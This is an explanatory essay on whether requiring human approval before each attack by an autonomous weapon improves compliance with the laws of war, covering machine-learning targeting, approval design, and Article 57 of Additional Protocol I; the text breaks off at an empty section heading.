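# Human approval before each attack by an autonomous weapon, and whether it improves compliance with the laws of war

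## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the question of approval

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. One proposed restriction, which lawyers call ex ante human approval, would require a person to authorise each attack before it begins. Supporters expect this to keep the weapons within international humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war. Critics doubt that having a person approve a machine's proposals would help much, and some think it may make matters worse, especially when the weapon relies on machine learning.

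### Weapons that select their own targets

Sari (2026) compares official definitions of autonomous weapons in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* and shows that they differ little. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, both describe a weapon that selects and "engages" (applies force to) targets without human intervention.

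The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how an autonomous weapon selects what to attack. The weapon carries a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Once activated, it attacks when its sensor readings match the profile. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably does not know, which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

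A loitering drone is an aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. A commander might send one to search ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles for at most an hour. The commander sets the type of target, the area and the time limit before launch, and the drone then selects which vehicle to attack.

Autonomy in this sense is older than modern artificial intelligence. In 1980 the US Navy first equipped a ship with the Phalanx, a gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles. The ICRC counts even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching.

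A weapon can use artificial intelligence without being autonomous, for instance if software only steers it. Decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and propose targets but apply no force themselves, are not autonomous weapons either. But approving a target proposed by such a system is much the same job as approving one chosen by a drone, so experience with one is relevant to the other.

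### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by a person's role in their use, and most later writers use its three terms. A drone can illustrate all three.

With a person *in the loop*, the drone finds a vehicle, sends its picture and position to an operator, and waits for approval. A target proposed this way is called a nomination. With a person *on the loop*, the drone attacks by itself unless a watching operator stops it, which is better described as supervision with a veto. With the person *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after launch, perhaps because the drone has no radio link.

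The practical difference is in what happens when the operator does not respond. An operator may be asleep, busy with another screen or cut off by jamming. The drone will then strike the vehicle if the operator has only a veto, but not if each attack needs approval.

Strictly speaking, a weapon is not autonomous while it waits for approval. An approval rule removes the weapon's defining feature, attacking without human intervention, and leaves the machine to search for and propose targets. The same hardware can often work with or without approval. A 2011 British military doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea, needed a human command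 to fire when Human Rights Watch described it, but an engineering journal had reported that it also had an automatic mode.

The line between a veto and no control at all is harder to draw. *Losing Humanity* cites an estimate that the operator of one American rocket-defence gun has half a second to override it. Human Rights Watch therefore classes a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, similarly says that an off switch alone hardly puts anyone in control of a sentry gun, and that having a veto and having no control differ by degree.

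Sources also use these labels differently. *Warfare*'s example of an on-the-loop weapon is a rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has selected, which would be in the loop under Human Rights Watch's scheme. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. A government's promise to keep people "in the loop" therefore means little unless it also specifies what happens when the operator does nothing.

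### What machine learning changes

Older autonomous weapons follow rules written by engineers, such as "fire at anything approaching above a set speed and below a set altitude". Nobody can write such a rule for recognising an armoured vehicle from the air. With machine learning, engineers instead collect thousands of images, label each one according to whether it shows an armoured vehicle, and feed them to a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are close to the labels. In deep learning, the model is a network of many layers. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) notes that such models work from raw data and can draw distinctions that no human trainer could program.

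The trained model gives each new image a score, such as 0.93 for "armoured vehicle". Engineers set a threshold, and the weapon treats anything that scores above it as a target. A higher threshold spares more civilian vehicles but misses more tanks. The score comes with no explanation, because it results from a long chain of arithmetic in which no step corresponds to "it has tracks and a turret". An operator who wants to know why the drone flagged a vehicle has to look at the image and make a fresh judgement.

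Even an accurate model can nominate many wrong targets where civilian vehicles far outnumber armoured ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. Over open country with ten armoured vehicles and twenty civilian ones, it will flag on average 9.5 armoured vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so about 4% of its nominations are wrong. Over a town with ten armoured vehicles and five hundred civilian ones, the same model will flag on average 9.5 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its nominations are wrong.

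Those error rates hold only for conditions like those in which engineers measured them. A model trained on clear summer images may fail in snow, in smoke or at dusk, or when crews drape nets over their vehicles, and it may still return a high score when it is wrong. The ICRC lists time of day, weather and enemy deception among the things a user must understand before an attack can be lawful. Training a system for every eventuality could require "impossibly" large data sets, even in fairly stable surroundings, according to an estimate that Hua reports.

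An autonomous weapon whose targeting behaviour comes from machine learning may be fixed before use or may keep learning in the field. If its makers fix the model's parameters before use, the model will give the same image the same score throughout a war, so earlier tests still apply to the weapon soldiers use. If the weapon keeps adjusting its parameters after deployment, it may come to behave in ways the testers never saw.

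Hua assumes that the weapons learn constantly, and much of the article's case that they are unpredictable depends on this. Only part of that case applies to a fixed model, which is just as opaque and just as exposed to unfamiliar conditions but does not change during use. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Hua thinks especially promising for war, does not have to continue in the field either, since developers can freeze its results. The law may treat the two kinds of weapon differently. In the ICRC's view, a weapon whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, in ways its user did not foresee, is likely to be indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful in any use. The ICRC also holds that states must review a weapon again whenever learning changes how it selects targets, which they could hardly do for a weapon that never stops learning.

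### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three duties in the laws of war matter most here, and all of them bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also forbids attacks that strike both indiscriminately. A commander breaches this duty by setting the drone to hit a certain type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles can be expected to trigger an attack too.

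*Proportionality* bans an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, and no formula sets how much harm is excessive. For example, an attacker would breach the rule by using a warhead likely to kill dozens of shoppers in a crowded market to destroy one broken-down armoured vehicle beside it.

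*Precautions in attack* are the duties to verify targets, to reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. They are set out mainly in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They require attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. For example, an operator who sees on the drone's camera that the "armoured vehicle" is an ambulance, and has the time and means to call off the strike, breaches these duties by letting it go ahead.

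Target profiles suit some of these rules better than others. Tanks and warships are military objectives by their nature, and their appearance is fair evidence of their status. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is carrying them, but its shape and heat signature are the same afterwards. People are harder still to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. In sensor data, this movement may resemble that of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

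### How the question arose

The dispute reached a wide public in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. *Losing Humanity* argued that where fighters wear no uniform, a soldier has to read people's intentions, which a machine cannot do. It gave the example of a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand the scene, but a robot might register one person running towards it and two armed people. The report also argued that proportionality requires human judgement, and that a court could not fairly hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon.

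Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied the next year in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013). He objected that the report had confused two sets of rules. Some rules outlaw a weapon as such, so biological weapons are illegal even against enemy soldiers. Others outlaw the misuse of a lawful weapon, such as shooting a civilian with a rifle. In Schmitt's view, a few conceivable autonomous weapons might be illegal as such, but the rest would be lawful unless people misused them. He also argued that a ban would give up weapons that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

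Schmitt called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". That reason is now dated, since the ICRC describes weapons with increasingly autonomous functions as a fact of contemporary conflicts. The distinction between a weapon and its use remains more relevant. If lawfulness depends mostly on how a weapon is used, the question becomes what conditions to place on its use, and approval of each attack is one of several possible conditions.

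In its April 2013 paper *Killer Robots*, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, asked the British government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". This required at least three things: the operator has adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a positive human action starts the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome. The phrase came to stand for such conditions. Article 36 (2015) explained that it included the word "meaningful" because control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

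The phrase "meaningful human control" spread more widely than its definition. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating it without the words "over individual attacks". The omission matters because limits set before launch might count as control over a weapon, whereas control over individual attacks, each begun by a human act, comes close to approval of each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 2013, 117 states agreed to the expert meeting that opened international talks on autonomous weapons. The idea of meaningful human control has been disputed ever since.

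In 2012 and 2013, both sides mostly imagined weapons that ran on programmed rules, or some future machine with a humanlike mind. Deep learning instead produced machines that could recognise targets well, though no one could say quite how. Many lawyers took this as a further reason to insist on human control. In 2020, Hua concluded nearly the opposite, that a blanket requirement for human approval could make compliance worse.

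### Three separate questions

People who argue about approval often mix up three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the law already requires a person to approve each attack. That depends on how treaties and customary law are interpreted, and the answer could be no even if approval saves many lives.

Whether approval makes unlawful attacks rarer is an empirical question. The answer depends on how often the machine nominates unlawful targets, how often people notice, and what they would have done without the machine. Approval also has a downside, because people make wrongful refusals, rejecting targets that it would have been lawful to attack. An operator who rejected every nomination would prevent all of a drone's strikes, both lawful and unlawful.

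Whether approval secures accountability is a separate question. If an operator approves two hundred nominated targets in a shift, spending a few seconds on each, and one turns out to be a bus, the approval has not protected the passengers. The log identifies the operator who approved the attack, but that does not settle whether a court could fairly convict them.

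## How an approval step works and what it is meant to prevent

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested a simple approval step at a base in North Carolina. A program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and prompted the soldiers to confirm the choice. After they decided it was right, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

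The corps later practised the whole sequence in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) lists the steps in *Building the Tech Coalition*: soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to the lawful ones, rank those, assign them to firing units and fire. The person who gives final approval therefore relies on many earlier choices by people and software, including any mistaken ones.

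### One nomination, from camera to strike

The drone in the earlier example, which searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles, now needs a person's approval before each attack. Its camera records a small patch of pixels on a road, and dust, darkness or netting can obscure the image. The approver can act only on what the drone reports, so they can reject a target it wrongly proposes but cannot recover anything that the camera or the software missed.

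A missed detection may let a tank get away, but the same software may also mark the people and cars near the target, and it could miss them too. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one collection of road pictures and tried it on another. The detector erred mostly by missing objects. If an aerial detector fails in the same way, an operator who sees no people or cars marked on the display has only weak evidence that the street is empty.

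The model next turns the picture into a score, say 0.93 for "armoured vehicle". An operator will naturally read this as a 93% chance, and it may be nothing of the kind. Many image classifiers end with a step that squeezes their raw outputs into numbers between zero and one. The results look like probabilities, but nothing in that step ties them to how often the model is right. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, measured the gap for a network that sorted 10,000 photographs into vehicles and animals. They fitted a correction:

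p = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

Here x is the network's score for "vehicle", and p estimates how often pictures with that score show a vehicle. If the scores were accurate probabilities, δ and γ would both equal 1 and p would equal x. The estimates were δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17. With these values, a score of 0.93 gives a probability of about 58%, and even 0.99 gives only 66%. Another network would need different corrections, but an operator who sees only the score cannot tell how large they should be.

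Engineers can correct the scores before a weapon goes into use, but the correction, like the model's error rates, may not hold in new conditions. Franck and colleagues worry about new types of vehicle appearing in the field. They propose a chart that shows when the scores stop matching outcomes. The chart works only if someone keeps checking what the objects were, which is hard after a missile has destroyed them. Better scores also do not mean better detection. In a fog test by Kuzucu and colleagues, also described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still located objects less well. Probasco reports that soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers, who were on hand, to improve it.

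The nominated target then appears on a screen. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, a yellow box marks a potential target in satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. People can check the software's labels, compare the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same display.

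Information missing from the display can matter more than what is shown. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, the operator can see the other candidates but gives them too little weight. In the second kind, the software has already filtered out the other candidates, and the operator can only approve or reject the one highlighted. Layout matters too, because approval becomes the default if approving takes one click and questioning takes five. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) makes the legal point that such systems shape what a decision-maker can anticipate, compare and justify before an attack.

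Meanwhile the vehicle may be driving towards trees, and the drone is using up its fuel. The time available to the approver also depends on how many other decisions are waiting. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that firing units will make a thousand decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. One person making all those decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. A targeting cell of twenty people, about the size of the corps' own, would have 72 seconds for each if its members did nothing else and never consulted one another.

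A careful approver checks the machine's nominated target against other sources, such as a second camera, a list of protected sites or a patrol nearby. These sources help only if they are current and independent of the machine's data. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that had once been part of a military base. Defense One (2026) reports a preliminary finding that intelligence staff had apparently missed a fence that had separated the school from the base for about a decade. Checking the nomination against that intelligence would not have exposed the mistake, because the two agreed.

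The approver can approve, refuse or ask for another look, for instance by sending the drone round again. The usual fear is that people approve too readily. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision windows turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Approvers can also refuse wrongly, which may leave a tank free to shell the town that the operator meant to protect.

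After approving an attack, someone has to keep watching the target and be able to divert the missile, because it may take half a minute to arrive and a bus may pull up in that time. The approval and any later abort order both travel over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces partly because they can work where the link fails.

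Designers also have to decide what happens after an operator refuses an attack. Suppose a drone proposes the same civilian lorry as a target on five passes, and a different operator reviews it each time. If each operator independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the attack, the chance that at least one does so is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). A correct refusal protects the driver only if the system records it and stops proposing that lorry.

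### What one approval can cover

Armies that require approval can differ in what a person approves, when they approve it, what information they have, and how free they are to refuse. A person may approve a single shot, a single target, an attack on several targets, a list of targets, or a whole class of them. They may do so seconds before impact or the previous afternoon. The information may range from a label and a score to live video with a map of nearby homes and hospitals. An operator who has to justify every refusal to a superior, but no approvals, is less free to refuse than one who can do so without giving a reason.

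The number of targets covered by one approval, the time spent reviewing them and the information available can vary independently. A commander could approve a long list of buildings after days of study, and an operator could approve a single shot knowing only a score. In practice, pressure on one of these tends to change the others. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that overloaded decision-makers will clear bottlenecks by bundling decisions together or deferring too much to the machine. Bundling puts more targets under each approval, which leaves less attention for each target.

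Official language often omits these distinctions. A bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). The bill lists the three as alternatives, although oversight might mean no more than a veto. The term "meaningful human control" is even broader. According to a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), some people take it to imply a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some of it by coding the targeting software.

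An example shows how much depends on the unit. An officer signs one approval, and the error rates are the invented ones used earlier: 4% of nominations over open country are wrong, and 2% of civilian vehicles are mistaken for armoured ones.

If the approval covers a single vehicle, the officer can study its picture and see that the road around it is empty. The vehicle's nomination as a target has a 4% chance of being wrong, and the officer could notice the mistake. The approval lapses once the drone has struck.

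If one approval covers a column of twelve vehicles, the officer sees the column and perhaps zooms in on three or four of them. If each identification had a 4% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 39% (1 − 0.96^12). The errors are probably not independent, since vehicles that travel with tanks usually belong to the same army. But an ambulance in the middle of the column is the kind of exception that a group approval will miss. The column may also scatter after the first hit, so that the last few vehicles are in a village by the time the drones reach them.

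If the approval covers every matching vehicle in the area for six hours, the officer has approved a description rather than particular vehicles. If a hundred different civilian vehicles drive through each hour, a 2% error rate means that about twelve of the six hundred will wrongly match, and the officer will have seen none of them. A tank crew may also climb out and surrender in the second hour, but the approval to attack their tank lasts all six. Such an approval is the same as limits set before launch, so the drone is again a fully autonomous weapon.

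### Roff and Moyes on judging each attack

Heather Roff, a researcher in international relations, wrote a briefing paper with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2016. A central question in the paper was how much one person's decision may cover. Hua, who opposes a blanket approval rule, cites it as the source of the demand for human approval before each attack.

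In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not real control. Article 36 had already argued the second point.

They then discuss the law on precautions, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that its drafters expected people to judge each attack individually. This judgement needs information about a particular place and time. A commander has less of that information, and so can predict less of what will happen, when the weapon operates over a wider area, for longer, and in more complicated surroundings.

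Military staffs distinguish the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, from the operational level of campaigns and the strategic level of the war as a whole. Roff and Moyes conclude that people must control attacks at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must apply legal judgement. A general who orders a campaign knows too little about each attack within it to make that judgement. They therefore conclude that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person has made a legal judgement about the new attack and ordered the weapon to proceed.

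One approval can cover several targets, because an attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how close together the objects must be or how long an attack may last. Striking the column of twelve could well count as one attack. The six-hour authorisation is much closer to what they fear, because autonomous weapons make it easy to call widely scattered strikes a single attack if the targets fit one description.

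The open definition of "attack" is a weakness, because an army could follow the rule but remove most of its effect by treating all six hours as one attack. Roff and Moyes recognise this danger and want the requirement for human control to stop the meaning of "attack" from widening. But the requirement applies to each attack, so a wider definition weakens the requirement too. To prevent this, governments would have to limit the duration and area of a single attack in minutes and metres, which the paper does not propose.

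They also ask for more than a decision at the right level. They want an informed user and someone who answers for the outcome, as Article 36 did in 2013, along with technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and people who are able to act in time. An officer who approves vehicles as targets one at a time but doesn't know how the model behaves in snow falls short of this standard. They are less strict about stopping a weapon than their reputation suggests. They accept that some systems will run faster than people can follow, and would allow another machine or process to intervene in place of a person.

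Whether existing law requires all this is disputed. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, similarly argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during a specific attack.

### What the approver is supposed to add

The precautionary case for approval treats the approver as a fail-safe, because people and models make different mistakes. A model that has learned what a troop carrier looks like may give a high score to one that children are climbing on in a village square, while a person would see that the children are playing. *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 working paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini, cites tests in which researchers deliberately try to make learning systems fail. These tests have produced strange and potentially catastrophic errors that a human operator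 would easily detect.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which software monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who slipped out of a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. This is one anecdote, and the analyst was looking for someone the software had lost, after another sensor had suggested that the person had left. An approver instead has to question a target the software has found, usually with no hint that anything is wrong. For the fail-safe to work, the approver needs a detailed image and time to look at it, and must not be misled by the same image that misled the software. A thermal blur that the model classifies as a tank may also look like one to a person. Only experiments can measure how often people catch such errors.

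An approver may also know things that no sensor picked up, such as that a ceasefire began at noon or that an aid convoy will use this road after three o'clock. This knowledge helps only if somebody has passed it on and the approver connects it with the target on the screen in time. An approver on another continent may know nothing about the road beyond what the display shows.

The model's score does not measure proportionality, because the model estimates only what the object is. Whether an attack would be excessive depends on who is nearby and on the military value of destroying the vehicle, which changes with the battle. A broken-down troop carrier, for example, matters more if it blocks the only bridge. Defina, in Grounded Curiosity, describes such decisions as value judgements that people must make. The approver needs both kinds of information to make this one, but a junior operator who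 can see the street may not know the plan, and a senior commander who knows the plan may not have seen the street. An approval rule therefore needs to ensure that whoever approves the attack has both.

Human approval can help when an enemy uses decoys to attract strikes, but not when it hides real targets from the software. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial object detectors, deals with patches that lower a detector's confidence so that a car escapes notice. If such a patch works, the software doesn't nominate the car as a target, so the approver has nothing to review. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes, and that side lost roughly half its forces. A decoy parked beside a block of flats would also put civilians in danger. A person might recognise the decoy, perhaps because nobody has walked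 near it for two days. But decoys can fool people too, and armies used inflatable tanks for that purpose long before target-recognition software existed. The approver will therefore often need a second kind of sensor, or a longer look than the software took.

The last benefit, slowing the attack down, requires hardly any judgement from the approver. If each approval takes ten seconds, one person can approve at most 360 attacks an hour, however carelessly they do it. Suppose a model starts to mistake buses for troop carriers after the first snow. Without an approval step, a large group of drones could destroy fifty buses within minutes. If one person had to approve each attack, news of the first few mistakes might arrive before the rest of the buses were hit.

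Requiring approval limits the pace of attacks only if there are few approvers and each approval covers one attack. Armed forces have strong reasons to add approvers and to let one approval cover several attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war with Iran, wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot. In the same statement, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes, he praised AI for reducing work that had taken hours or even days to seconds. A military that buys software for its speed will also want faster approvals.

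### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

A single rule for every weapon looks doubtful because the benefits depend so much on circumstances. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the universities of Cagliari and Naples, reject such a rule, whether loose or strict. The Dutch government had suggested that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this helps little with targets that turn up unexpectedly, and that it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, possibly among civilians. They also object to equally strict control of every weapon, because it would hamper defences against incoming rockets, for which a veto may be enough.

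They work instead with five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, and a supervising person can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals set at launch, with no further human involvement.

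Approval of each attack is level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini make levels 1 and 2 the default and would permit less human control only as an exception that states had agreed on internationally, although many people regard level 3 as the cautious option. Level 3 could be enough for targets that planners already know about and have mapped, because people have in effect made the decision beforehand. It could also be enough for unexpected targets in simple surroundings, if a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there. Level 4 might do for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx gun. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

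Some features move a weapon back up the scale towards stricter human control because they make its behaviour harder to predict. The paper lists loitering, swarming and "learned decision-making". The drone over the town at least loiters, and arguably uses learned decision-making too. For such a weapon, Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept an operator approving nominations one at a time. The operator would have to choose among several candidates or find the target without the software's help.

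This has some merit, because choosing between candidates requires comparing them, while a single nomination encourages approval. Talbert makes the same complaint about the one bright box. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, since software that narrows three hundred candidates to three has already eliminated most of the options. It is also unclear what "learned decision-making" covers. If it includes every weapon that recognises targets with a trained model, whether or not the model is fixed, the exceptions at level 3 would hardly ever apply to new weapons.

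Amoroso and Tamburrini also assume that the approver understands the machine. They want approvers to have training on the system's limits, understandable information about how it processes data, and an explanation of why it proposes a particular target. Engineers can supply the training, but explaining the choice of target is much harder when the system uses deep learning.

### Keeping the weapon at human speed

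Good information does not help an approver who has no time to read it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Defina had already suggested that autonomous systems may need to run "at human speed".

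ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik wrote in 2026, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Viteznik imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose console labels a boat hostile with a score of 94%. The officer has time to read the score, but not to check whether the radio signal came from the boat in the picture or whether the training data included that kind of hull from that angle. The officer approves the attack, and the system logs the approval.

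The five-second figure rests mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. But a driver mostly has to work out where the other cars are, which is easier than judging whether a boat is a lawful target and who else might be aboard. The studies therefore make five seconds plausible as the time needed to take in a scene, but provide little evidence about the time needed to judge it. For an upper limit, Viteznik cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position reports made combat identification worse. That research shows the harm of stale data, and a pause during which the operator still sees a live picture may not have the same effect.

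A pause also does not limit how many attacks can be approved at once. Viteznik's rule sets a five-second delay for each recommendation, so twenty recommendations could appear together and all become attacks five seconds later. The rule would cap attacks at 720 an hour if an approver took recommendations one at a time. Viteznik presents the five seconds as a bare minimum. In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet after having less than ten seconds to react, and Viteznik does not claim that the rule would have prevented it.

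The obvious military objection is that an enemy without such a rule would shoot first. Viteznik replies that American forces already work with delayed data, and that even fast air defences leave their supervisors a few seconds. The proposal exempts systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, where the speed of the incoming fire determines the time available, and commanders could waive the rule when operations required it. How much the rule slowed attacks would depend on how freely commanders waived it.

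Others would put the delay where judgement is most at risk. Two scientists at the British defence ministry's laboratory want systems that require human input at specific steps of the targeting process, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Talbert proposes three specific measures. The person who finds a target should not authorise the attack. The screen should hide the machine's score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement, because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. The person who authorises the strike should have to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

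These measures take staff and time. Talbert accepts that some of them would be impractical in small units or in defensive fights that last seconds. Talbert also accepts that people under pressure will find ways to avoid them. An operator could, for example, paste the same sentence into the box for every target in a shift.

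## Whether the law already requires approval of each attack

No treaty on the laws of war states that a person must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Anyone who thinks the duty already exists must derive it from more general rules, chiefly Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Human approval could help fulfil several duties under that article, but it is much less clear that approval is the only way to fulfil them.

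### Article 57 clause by clause

The article's main clauses differ in whom they address. The ICRC matches each to a numbered rule in its study of customary law.

| Clause | Duty | Whom the clause names | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians during military operations | Nobody in particular | 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 16 |
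| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods so as to avoid or minimise civilian harm, as far as feasible | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 17 |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 18 |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Nobody in particular | 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit | Nobody in particular | 20 |
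| 57(3) | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | Nobody in particular | 21 |

The duty of constant care is the broadest. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a 1987 commentary that takes "military operations" to cover all movements and manoeuvres for the purpose of combat. An army therefore owes this duty even while its drone is circling and has found no target. Jensen also quotes a group of cyber warfare experts who read "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation throughout an operation, not only during preparation.

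The duties in paragraph 2(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically fulfil them. Most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat in which a junior officer has to decide. Sari cites the British military manual, under which the test is whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. By that test, the duties apply to both the commander who launches a drone and an operator who can approve or refuse the targets it nominates. The clause does not specify how many decisions there must be, or how soon before the strike someone must make them.

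The duty to verify a target is a duty to make an effort, so an attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has not breached it. An early draft of the rule would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the conference settled on requiring attackers to do everything feasible. Military considerations can limit what is feasible, such as the danger to troops sent to take a closer look or the need for a surveillance aircraft elsewhere.

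States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires that it be more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. If a nomination scored at 0.93 had a 58% chance of being correct, as with the miscalibrated network described earlier, it would meet Norway's standard but presumably not France's.

The clause on means and methods covers the choice of weapon. It gets less attention in this debate than the words about those who plan or decide on an attack, but it provides the best legal argument for requiring approval of at least some attacks.

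Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that its target is unlawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If nobody is watching, a drone could dive at an ambulance without the mistake becoming apparent to anyone. Requiring approval would help by making somebody look, but so would having a supervisor who can veto the attack.

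### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, but they must still obey customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding.

Even lawyers who reject an approval duty accept most of the duties in Article 57 as customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, treat the article's rule on precautions as customary, and Jensen takes the same view of paragraph 2. Their arguments against an approval duty therefore do not depend on the United States not having joined the treaty.

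The customary rules differ from the treaty, however. As the ICRC's study words them, they address "each party to the conflict" rather than the people who plan or decide. An argument that the treaty's words presuppose a human decision-maker is therefore stronger against France than against the United States. The customary rule on cancellation also limits a party's duty to doing everything feasible to stop the attack, while paragraph 2(b) of the treaty has no such qualification.

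### When an attack begins and ends

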